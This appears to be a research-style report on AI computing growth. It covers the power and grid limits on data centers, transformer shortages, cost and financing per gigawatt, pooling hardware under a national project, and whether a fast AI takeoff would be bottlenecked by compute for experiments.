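On-site gas generators can let a data center start running before its grid connection is complete. SpaceXAI used mobile generators to start its first Memphis site with 100,000 H100s in September 2024, up to eight months before the site had a full 150 MW connection to the public grid.

At about $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion. If they stay useful for five years, leaving them idle for those eight months would have wasted about $400 million. A permanent 150 MW gas plant would cost around $525 million, based on an Epoch AI estimate of $3.5 billion for a plant that can run a 1 GW data center. But such a plant lasts for decades, and mobile generators can be rented or moved to the next site, so SpaceXAI probably gained much more from the eight months of early power than it paid for them.

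Epoch AI says that SpaceXAI may have installed many of its gas turbines before it had permits to run them. Other developers can't count on doing the same, especially where residents already object to the pollution.

On-site gas can also be the slowest part of a project, as it was for the idle tents at Meta's Prometheus site.

### Batteries and cuts at peak hours

A grid has to meet its highest demand of the year, so for most of the year it has capacity to spare. A data center that agrees to use less electricity at the busiest times can sometimes connect without waiting for new power stations or lines.

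Epoch AI describes agreements under which a data center would sharply cut its electricity use for 1 to 5% of the time, or about 90 to 440 hours a year. A site that shut down completely for 5% of the time would lose three months of computing over five years. Opening a year earlier would far outweigh that loss, if the agreement made it possible.

The owner may be able to avoid even that loss. Batteries can supply a site for a few hours and recharge when demand falls, but they can't replace a missing power plant because they don't generate electricity. Diesel generators could in principle run for longer, but US rules impose major permitting requirements on sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Epoch AI says a gigawatt of diesel generators could reach that threshold within hours.

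Inference is easier to move than training. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that the US energy secretary's advisory board thinks some inference requests could be sent to regions where the grid is under less strain. The board still thinks the industry needs more firm power, mainly from new gas plants together with solar, wind and batteries.

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, can cut off data centers in an emergency. O'Donovan reports in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* that legislators gave it this authority because of a 2021 winter storm, which left millions of people without power and killed more than 200 while industrial sites kept running. A company planning a long training run in Texas now has to allow for being cut off.

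### Transformers and switchgear

A site also needs transformers, which lower the voltage from the transmission line to a level the buildings can use, and switchgear, the switches and breakers that isolate faults. These come from different factories than turbines and have their own waiting lists. Generating power on site doesn't avoid this wait, because a gas plant also needs switchgear and usually transformers.

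GE Vernova bought the transformer maker Prolec in February 2026, but Strazik doesn't expect the company's investments in Prolec's factories to raise output significantly until 2028. GE Vernova has also agreed to buy Trench, which makes parts for high-voltage equipment, including bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's metal casing. The purchase won't add output by itself, and it won't close until the second half of 2027.

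The shortage of grid equipment may be a little less severe than the one for turbines. finanzen.at's *GE Vernova's Orders Jumped 96%* (2026) reports that orders at the company's grid equipment division fell 9% in the third quarter of 2026. But one large project can change a quarter's total a lot, and Strazik expects the fourth quarter to be the division's best of the year. Its prices on new orders are also set to rise by a high single-digit percentage in 2026, which doesn't suggest that demand is weakening.

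### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center trying to connect to the ERCOT grid. ERCOT responded the same day by halting Batch Zero. It also stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to switch on, so even a finished building could be left without grid power.

The order probably exempted data centers in about 50 counties outside the ERCOT region, along with sites that run only on their own generators, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The pause therefore gave developers another reason to build their own gas plants.

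On September 21 Abbott made that harder by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centers until ERCOT finished its audit. Kern reports that, according to two campaign groups, the regulator mailed preliminary approvals within days for three gas-fired projects meant to supply data centers. Abbott's press secretary said no permits had been approved. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the regulator said it had suspended the permits the groups had noticed. The regulator then shut down its automatic filing system and made developers apply on paper.

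Permits resumed on November 16 after a pause of about eight weeks, and the first new permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. But as of November 28 there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause, which began almost four months earlier. ERCOT's reports on the audit are due on December 10, and state regulators plan to discuss them a week later.

A change of governor could delay projects further. Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passes new laws. She takes office on January 19.

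The pause may have affected Abilene. The November opening date for its last two buildings is based on overhead images, which can't show whether ERCOT has approved their power. If those buildings rely on the grid rather than the campus's gas plant, that approval could still be pending.

### China and the Gulf

China's grid is about twice the size of America's, so the same AI power demand takes up about half as large a share of it. That probably makes spare capacity easier to find, but it doesn't necessarily mean that a gigawatt site gets connected faster. Chips also limit China's largest sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

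The Gulf states have much smaller grids. Epoch AI thinks countries with small power supplies can still host a few gigawatt-scale sites, but would have to build new power stations before they could host dozens. They would then compete with US developers for the same turbines.

### Is power the binding limit?

Many people in the industry say that power is what holds AI back. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that he had chips he couldn't plug in. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* quotes him as saying "I don't have warm shells to plug into", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling. His problem was therefore partly slow construction, not just the lack of electricity in the headline. It was also one company's problem, at a time when memory was only beginning to run short.

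CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from the premise that electricity is the tightest limit on US computing capacity. Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, saying much the same. Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Bottleneck* (2026) reports similar findings from Bloom Energy, which has an interest in the conclusion because it sells fuel cells to data centers.

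The main counterargument is that power is cheap compared with chips. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* cites the $3.5 billion estimate for a gas plant, which is about 9% of the standard $38 billion for a gigawatt site. If the plant cost 50% more, the total would rise by less than 5%. An AI company can therefore outbid almost any other buyer, or pay for an inefficient generator that is available now.

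This argument works well for one company but much less well for all companies together, because higher bids don't produce more turbines until the factories expand. GE Vernova's prices for new gas contracts have risen only 10 to 20% in a year, so it is rationing its output mainly by making customers wait.

AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026) describes a model by Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov that also points to chips as the limit. In the model, US AI systems produce about 125 tokens (short pieces of text) per person per day, while the available energy could support about 44,500. The comparison uses 2024 infrastructure and treats the country's energy as a single pool, so it shows that the US isn't running out of electricity, but not that any particular site can get connected. The model also projects that the limit will shift from chips to power by 2028.

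The shortages of 2026 fit this view. Memory makers can't fill their orders, and TSMC's teams checked whether US data centers had enough power and were reassured. If power were already the tighter limit, many chips would be sitting in warehouses and buyers would be cutting orders.

But the next two years need far more power than the last two. The world's AI chips need about 34 to 40 GW of IT power today, judging by the installed stock and the average efficiency of known sites. Suppose computing capacity keeps growing 2.5x a year and each watt does 1.4 times as much computation every year, as it has at the record sites. Power needs would then grow about 1.8x a year:

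growth over two years = (2.5 / 1.4)² ≈ 3.2

That means another 75 to 88 GW of IT power, or roughly 90 to 120 GW of electricity supply including cooling and other overheads. The true figure is probably higher, because chips already installed don't become more efficient. GE Vernova would make only 60 GW of gas equipment for all its customers in two years, even at its planned 2030 rate.

Other manufacturers, spare grid capacity, cuts in electricity use at peak hours and power plants already under construction can fill much of the gap. Chips will probably remain the tighter limit through 2027. Power could easily become the tighter limit in 2028, because it is already too late to order most of the large turbines that would prevent this.

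## How much faster could money or a government make it?

When all AI companies spend more at once, they mostly raise prices until new plants open, although any one company can still get more hardware by outbidding the others. A government could instead pool existing machines, which might give one project five to eight times the computing capacity of the largest AI developer, but this would only work once.

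### What a gigawatt costs

In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that 1 GW of IT power typically cost $44 billion, with $30 billion going to computing hardware and $14 billion to buildings, cooling, electrical equipment, labor and land. Epoch AI has since lowered its standard figure to $38 billion, but Nvidia's next chips will probably raise the cost again. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn, which builds AI servers, expects each gigawatt to need up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or about $32 billion for the racks alone.

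*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports other estimates, from $35 billion per gigawatt by the research firm Bernstein to $60 billion by Nvidia. Bernstein thinks Nvidia was looking ahead to later, more expensive chips. Estimates also differ depending on whether they count IT power or the total power of the site. Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power was equivalent to about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power.

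Anthropic's recent borrowing is a useful check because lenders have committed money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt for a little over 1 GW of Google's AI chips, and another $15.2 billion for buildings with 1.43 GW of IT power. Together, these come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, or slightly more if the building owners are also investing their own money. A range of $38 billion to $47 billion therefore seems reasonable for a machine ordered today.

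Most of the cost of using such a machine is the hardware wearing out or becoming obsolete. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running 1 GW of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year. To spread the purchase price over the machine's life, it charges 24% of the cost of servers and networking each year and 13% of the cost of the facility. With the standard figures, that gives

0.24 × $26 billion + 0.13 × $12 billion ≈ $7.8 billion a year

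Electricity adds only about $0.6 billion. If the hardware lasted just three years, the total would rise to about $13 billion, so an owner who starts a machine six months late loses much of what it paid for.

### What the 2026 budgets could buy

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That would pay for 15 to 19 machines with 1 GW of IT power, at $38 billion to $47 billion each. But Epoch AI lists only two sites that large worldwide, and the four companies own only one of them, Amazon's New Carlisle.

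Some of the money goes to things other than AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses. Its cloud division accounted for only about 65% of the company's capital spending in the third quarter, and that division runs plenty of ordinary computing as well as AI.

Much of the rest pays for machines that don't exist yet. Google says about 35% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to data centers, and a building under construction now may not hold a working chip until 2027 or 2028. Fitzgerald also notes that Meta is paying a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, which it won't start leasing until 2028 and 2029.

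The largest reason is probably that companies spread their machines over many sites. Arnold (2026), an analyst at BloombergNEF, reports that data centers with more than 23 GW of capacity were under construction at 831 sites at the end of September 2025. That is an average of 28 MW per site. (The total is far above the 5 GW that Axios reported for February 2026, so the two must define "under construction" differently.)

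The computing capacity does seem to be arriving. If the sales trend has held, the world bought about 22 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, which would need about 18 GW with chips like Abilene's. The four companies and Oracle owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, and the same share of the new chips would need about 13 GW. The four companies spent just over $515 billion in those nine months, enough for 11 to 14 GW. This rough comparison suggests that the capacity that could have gone into very large supercomputers is mostly spread across hundreds of smaller ones.

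In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). A company waiting on late suppliers can't get its machines sooner by approving a larger budget.

### Can the money keep growing?

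The large technology companies used to pay for their data centers out of the cash their businesses brought in, but that cash is running short. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while cash from operations was growing 23%. It expected spending to exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026.

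That is about what happened. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in that quarter. A year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. Microsoft still had a surplus of $18.6 billion, less than half of the other three companies' combined shortfall.

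Google and Meta crossed the line earlier than Epoch AI's trend implied, which was early 2027 for Google and the third quarter of that year for Meta. But a single quarter can mislead. Google's result included a European fine and the cost of stocking up on chips it planned to sell. Over the past twelve months, the four companies still had a combined surplus of $62 billion.

These companies can spend more cash than they earn and still be profitable, because they pay for a server immediately but count its cost against profits over several years. All five were profitable in June. They can also borrow or sell shares. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling securities and Meta $95 billion, with chip suppliers supporting Meta's sale. But investors have become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell 13% after its October results, cutting its market value by about $500 billion.

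AI developers have less cash than these companies, so Anthropic is a harder test of whether lenders will finance construction. When it announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. In a case study, Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

A company set up for this one deal borrows money to buy racks of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which earns money from supplying the chips, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic defaults. Google has made a similar promise for the buildings.

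| Part of the chip debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the pace of borrowing depends on deliveries. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing. That seems right for the next year or two.

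It's less clear that the arrangement can grow much larger. Lenders took only 13% of the chip debt without Broadcom's support. Broadcom and its partners want the same platform to pay for more than 20 GW by the end of 2028, which on similar terms would require guarantees on about $600 billion. The guarantees are also most likely to fail when lenders need them. If demand for AI collapsed, Anthropic might stop paying just as AI chips lost most of their resale value and Broadcom's sales fell.

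Some in the industry already think money is the tighter limit. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck, noting that meeting demand of 156 GW by 2030 would require nearly $7 trillion. It was introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that can't fund construction with income from another large business. Capital may well be the main problem for these companies, but Microsoft's main problem in 2026 was clearly late deliveries.

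Money could become the limit for everyone later in the decade. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If the leading developers end up using most of the world's chips and want to keep growing their computing power 4x a year, total spending would have to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

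### What happens when everyone buys at once

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the takeoff question widely known, expects computing power to rise roughly in proportion to funding at first, since twice the money buys twice as many computers (chapter 4). Cloud services could speed this up, because a project could rent machines without waiting for delivery. He adds that a program that runs on a personal computer could be scaled up thousands of times for about a million dollars, but one that needs a supercomputer would cost far more to scale.

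Bostrom then expects prices to rise as AI systems take up a growing share of the world's computers. Investors would bid for machines until the cost of running one more copy of an AI roughly equaled the income that copy brought in. Later, high prices would lead chipmakers to produce more at existing plants and build new ones.

This describes today's market well, except that the largest AI developers have already reached the stage of rising prices. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, and it thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. Bostrom also mentions a one-time gain of perhaps ten to a hundred times from custom-made chips. Developers probably already have most of that gain, because Nvidia's and Google's chips are designed for AI.

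A company that buys 4% of the world's new AI chips can get twice as many by paying enough to move ahead of other customers. Everyone else then gets about 4% fewer, and prices may hardly change.

In 2025, the supply of high-bandwidth memory allowed at most 11% more AI chips to be made. If every buyer had doubled its budget that year, they would have spent twice as much on 1.11 times as many chips, and the average price would have risen by about 80%. The extra revenue would have given suppliers a strong reason to expand, but new fabs take years to build.

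A single buyer can get computing power sooner by paying more. Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI gives it all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. At $8.5 billion per gigawatt, that would cover the full annual cost of owning and running about 1.8 GW. Colossus 2 has 1.25 GW in total, and Colossus 1 is much smaller, so Anthropic appears to be paying well above cost for machines that were already working.

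### From $100 million to $100 billion

A participant in an online reading group on Bostrom's book argued that hardware could grow a thousandfold very quickly. If the first powerful AI ran on $100 million of hardware, a large government could raise $100 billion, rent or build a thousand times as much, and run a thousand copies. The participant thought a gain of this size was plausible for any system that started on less than $1 billion of hardware.

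Whether this works depends on how much of the world's hardware the larger system would need. Abilene cost about $31,000 per H100e, including its buildings, so $100 million buys roughly 3,300 H100e. The table compares a thousandfold increase with the roughly 40 million H100e installed today.

| Starting hardware | Cost | A thousand times as much | Share of today's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100e | $0.25 million | 8,000 H100e | 0.02% |
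| 3,300 H100e | $100 million | 3.3 million H100e | 8% |
| 33,000 H100e | $1 billion | 33 million H100e | About 80% |
| 1 million H100e | $31 billion | 1 billion H100e | 25 times the stock |

The claim only just holds for the $100 million system. At current rates, factories make 3.3 million H100e in about five weeks, but other customers have already ordered those chips. Renting would be quicker. Renting 3.3 million H100e at cost would take about $23 billion a year, so the $100 billion leaves plenty to outbid other users. The government would need about twelve deals the size of Colossus 1, which it could plausibly arrange within months.

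The claim doesn't hold for the $1 billion system, because no buyer could rent four-fifths of the world's AI chips at close to today's prices, and making another 33 million H100e would take the whole industry most of a year. An AI that needed a machine like Abilene could grow at most 40x, even if it took every AI chip in the world.

A simple formula gives the largest possible increase:

increase = (share of the stock one buyer can get × 40 million) / starting H100e

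A buyer who can get a tenth of the stock can grow a thousandfold only if it starts with at most 4,000 H100e (about $120 million of hardware). This limit rises as the stock grows. In mid-2025, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) valued all the AI training hardware in the United States at about $99 billion after depreciation, so a thousandfold increase from $100 million of hardware would have required all of it.

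### Taking over machines that already exist

The leading AI developers use less of the world's AI hardware than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five developers had at the end of 2025, including both owned and rented chips.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
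| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI had about 3.5 million chips between them, a little over a fifth of the roughly 16 million that were probably running worldwide. (If chips took six months to install instead of three, only about 12 million were running and the three companies' share was about 30%.) Adding the developers inside Google and Meta brings the total to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million. The remaining chips did work such as choosing what people see on Instagram, running smaller companies' models, and serving Google's cloud customers.

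A project that merged all five developers would have had 3.5 times as much hardware as OpenAI alone, and one that took every AI chip in the world would have had about nine times as much.

The possible gain is shrinking because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. Forecasts that Epoch AI cites put each of them at 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, or very roughly 5 to 7 million H100e. The world's total would then be only five to eight times what either company has. If their combined share started at a fifth and kept growing by a third each year, it would reach about 80% within five years.

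A developer can also redirect its own machines to research. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity to serve customers and half for research and training. It could double the capacity for research and training by shutting down ChatGPT, but it would lose most of the revenue that pays for the chips.

Contracts make it hard to take machines from other users. Anthropic could rent Colossus 1 quickly because one company controlled the site and wanted to rent it out. Most capacity is harder to free up. Anthropic's chip lease runs for five years, and the initial lease at Lake Mariner, one of the sites built for Anthropic, runs for ten. A rival would have to pay these users to leave early. A government might be able to force them out, but it would probably face lawsuits and demands for compensation, and the users' services would stop.

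### Training across sites

Redirected chips would sit in hundreds of buildings, which makes it much harder to train one model on all of them.

Each site usually gets a full copy of the model and a different share of the training examples. At each step, the sites calculate changes to the model's adjustable numbers, average those changes, and update their copies. If a model has a trillion of these numbers and each change takes two bytes, every site has to send about 16 trillion bits per step. A link that carries 10 trillion bits a second would take 1.6 seconds, a small delay if each step takes 20 seconds. A link a hundred times slower would take 160 seconds, leaving the chips idle most of the time.

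Distance therefore matters less than cable capacity, and the sites need dedicated high-capacity fiber between them. They can also exchange changes less often, but their copies of the model then drift apart and the training may work less well. Using different kinds of chips makes training across sites harder, because Google's and Amazon's chips run different software from Nvidia's, and a slow site can hold up the rest.

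Some kinds of training are easier to split across sites. When a model learns by attempting tasks, most of the computation can go into producing the attempts. Separate sites can produce them with little communication and send only the results to the site that updates the model.

The five largest sites together have about 4.9 million H100e, so a run that used all of them would have 3.3 times as much hardware as one at Colossus 2. But SpaceXAI, Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each own one, so no company could combine them without its competitors' agreement, though a government might be able to.

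### A national AI project

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated what the US government could achieve if it took charge of AI development. They assumed that it would have ample political support, bring private companies' AI hardware under one project, and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project (0.4%) or the Apollo program (0.8%) did at its peak. Today those shares would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

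Berg and Ho estimated the hardware in two ways. The first starts with the Apollo budget for three years, sets aside 20% for costs other than hardware, and assumes that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year. The chips this would buy, running at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days, could do about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. The second extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to US companies and gives 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. They settled on a training run using about 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They thought this would put AI training about two years ahead of its trend.

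The 7.4 GW estimate of the power needed is almost certainly too low. It is based on the assumption that chips running at 40% of their peak speed would draw 40% of their full power. But chips draw a lot of electricity while they wait for data, and a site has to be able to supply them at full load. At full power, they would need 18.5 GW (7.4 / 0.4).

Other evidence suggests that the project would need even more power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 GW, which implies at least 18 GW for 27 million H100e. With chips like Abilene's, 27 million H100e would need about 22 GW of IT power, and more for cooling. The 8.8 GW of new gas plants planned for 2027, which Berg and Ho argued could supply the whole project, would cover less than half of either estimate, so their conclusion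 that power wouldn't hold the project back no longer follows.

Berg and Ho's hardware estimate, by contrast, now looks too low. The world has about 40 million H100e. If Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle still own 71% of that, they have about 28 million. A government that took over those chips tomorrow would have what Berg and Ho expected at the end of 2027 a year early, although it would have to train across hundreds of sites to use them all.

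Private spending has also passed that government budget. Epoch AI found that investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, nearly twice the Apollo share. Another $244 billion a year would buy about 6.4 GW of computing capacity, or 8 million H100e if the chips were like Abilene's. That is around a fifth of the world's annual output, and most of those chips would otherwise have gone to American companies.

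A national project would gain mainly by pooling hardware. Berg and Ho found that Apollo-level spending was about what Nvidia's sales trend already implied. They also found that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's computing capacity by four or five, which they thought would put that project about a year ahead.

The government could also use its legal powers to shorten some waits. Under the Defense Production Act, it can require American suppliers to fill its orders first. Berg and Ho suggest using the act to get generating equipment and even to take electricity from existing power plants. Priority orders could move one huge site to the front of the queue for turbines and transformers, which might save it years, but other customers would wait longer. Faster permits, by contrast, could help every project at once.

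The act is much less useful for chips, because TSMC, SK hynix, Samsung and ASML do most of the relevant manufacturing abroad. Washington can press their governments and offer them money, but it can't order the companies to serve an American project first. Berg and Ho also warn that a war over Taiwan, one of the more likely reasons for starting such a project, could cut off the supply of new chips.

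## Would a fast takeoff need new machines?

A fast takeoff probably wouldn't need new machines at the start. A site with a million H100e could run tens of thousands of copies of a human-level AI, and perhaps millions. It's much less certain that those copies could keep AI research accelerating, because the research also needs a lot of computation for experiments.

### The hardware overhang argument

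Researchers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec used to argue that cheap enough computers would bring human-level AI within a few decades. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered what would happen if the computers arrived on time but the software came much later.

*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) summarizes the argument that a fast takeoff might not need new machines. An AI can use extra hardware to think faster, run a larger version of itself or work as many copies. If the software arrives decades after sufficient hardware, computers will by then be far more powerful than one human-level AI needs. Its owner could immediately run a great many copies, so the takeoff could be very sudden.

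Sandberg thought software progress might well be slow because it depends on rare insights and on experiments that must happen one after another. He doubted that 10,000 people could do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten. Computer hardware had also improved a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable improvement in AI.

If the software comes early, the first human-level AI will probably need about the largest machine its developers can afford, leaving little hardware to run copies. The takeoff could then be no faster than hardware growth. Sandberg concluded that an early takeoff would be gradual and a late one sharp. Only the late case has a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* makes the same distinction.

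Today's developers train each leading model on one of their largest machines, but running a copy takes only a tiny part of that machine. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that the same hardware can run large numbers of copies when training ends. There can therefore be an overhang even if no chips are idle today.

Some people have used the overhang argument as a reason to develop AI as fast as possible. They reasoned that if the best systems always needed most of the world's hardware, the number of copies could never jump suddenly. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this reason in 2023 and then rushed to build far more hardware, which would make any overhang larger. The argument also assumes that the best systems will continue to need that much hardware. But an AI that needed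 a large share of the world's chips might find better algorithms and soon run a thousand copies on the same chips.

### How many copies a million H100e could run

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) calculates the number of copies by dividing the computing power available for inference by the amount one copy uses. Developers of leading models rarely publish the figures needed for this calculation, so the example below assumes a model size and an efficiency.

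Suppose a human-level AI uses 100 billion adjustable numbers to produce each token (about three-quarters of a word). Each number takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so one token takes 2 × 10^11 operations. Epoch AI estimates that current models write a thousand words in ten seconds. At that speed, one copy of the AI produces about 133 tokens a second. A million H100e can do 1.979 × 10^21 operations a second at their peak, but chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so suppose they reach 10% of that peak.

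copies = (0.1 × 1.979 × 10^21) / (133 × 2 × 10^11) ≈ 7.4 million

The result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Each copy could also work day and night, for more than four times the hours of a person with a 40-hour week.

| Computation per copy | Copies on 1 million H100e | Copies on the world's 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 7.4 million | 300 million |
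| 100 times more | 74,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 times more | 740 | 30,000 |
| 7.4 million times more | 1 | 40 |

A copy might need a hundred times more computation because the model is much larger or works through many possible answers before choosing one. A million H100e could then run 74,000 copies, still far more than the number of researchers at any AI company. The site would hold fewer than ten copies only if each needed about a million times more computation than in the example.

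Training provides a rough check that doesn't depend on the model's size. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so a site that trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days could generate 90 trillion in the next 100 days at the same efficiency. That is enough to run about 78,000 copies, or about 20,000 at a quarter of that efficiency.

A single copy of a model built roughly like today's therefore can't use the full computing capacity of the machine that trained it. Only a very different kind of AI could, one that learned from thousands of times less text or did thousands of times more computation for each word it wrote.

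### Why copies may not be enough

AI research needs ideas and tests to find out which ones work, and every test ties up chips. A researcher who thinks of a better training method will usually train one small model with the change and another without it, then repeat the comparison at larger sizes.

These experiments take up most of the computation that AI companies use for research and development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D computation for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. In March 2026 Epoch AI found that final runs also made up a minority of spending on R&D computation at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending before going public. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that both spend much more on experiments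 than on final runs, even though smaller companies should need fewer experiments because they can learn from what the leaders have already worked out.

If a company used all its machines to run copies of AI researchers, it would also have no chips left for their experiments.

Some experiments take weeks no matter how many researchers are waiting for the result. Ho and Whitfill (2025) illustrate this point in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* by saying that even infinitely many Alec Radfords, after the researcher who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes.

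Large numbers of researchers can't always make up for lower ability either. Standard economic models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers implausible. A million copies of a mediocre AI researcher might therefore achieve less than you would expect from their number.

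### A formula for the limit

Economists often describe output from two inputs that can partly replace each other with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computation available for research, and L is research labor, both human and AI. The weight a sets how much computation matters relative to labor, and ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), and the pace can rise without limit as labor grows, even if computation is fixed. When ρ is below zero, a fixed amount of computation limits the pace, however much labor is added.

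Suppose computation stays at 1, the weights are equal and ρ = −0.2. The formula becomes

Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2)]^(−5)

With ten times the labor, L^(−0.2) is 0.63, the bracket is 0.82 and Y is about 2.8. With a thousand times the labor, L^(−0.2) is 0.25, the bracket is 0.63 and Y is about 10. As labor grows without limit, L^(−0.2) approaches zero, the bracket approaches 0.5 and Y approaches 2^5, or 32, so no number of AI researchers could make software progress more than 32 times faster than today.

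| Research labor | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.3x | 2.8x | 3.0x | 3.2x |
| 1,000 times | 3.8x | 10x | 18x | 32x |
| 1 million times | 4.0x | 24x | 109x | 1,000x |
| Unlimited | 4x | 32x | 1,024x | No ceiling |

The value of ρ hardly matters for the first tenfold increase in labor, but it matters enormously for a millionfold increase.

Doubling the machines doubles the ceiling. Labor is already unlimited there, so doubling the machines has the same effect as doubling both inputs, which doubles output. Machines also become more valuable well before the ceiling. With ρ = −0.2 and a thousand times today's labor, doubling the labor again would raise the pace of progress by only 14%, while doubling the machines would raise it by 73%. If this formula describes AI research well, a company with plenty of AI researchers would want new machines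 even more than companies do today.

### Can software progress continue without more machines?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software, while hardware stays roughly fixed. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* treats this as unlikely by default. Epoch AI thinks an explosion would be about as likely as not if AI research needed only researchers. But it considers that assumption most likely wrong, because research also needs data from experiments.

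Nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so Epoch AI looked at manufacturing instead. One study of US factories implies a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI says a limit this strong would end any explosion before software became ten times more efficient. Davidson calculates that it would cap progress at about six times today's pace.

Epoch AI also notes that among the kinds of software it has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in computation for experiments and the fastest progress. This fits the idea that experiments drive progress, but companies may have put more of every resource into a promising field.

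Davidson thinks the manufacturing comparison is weak. In factory data, the ratio of workers to equipment typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply research labor by many thousands. The data also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at their level of work were as good as the top employee instead of the median one.

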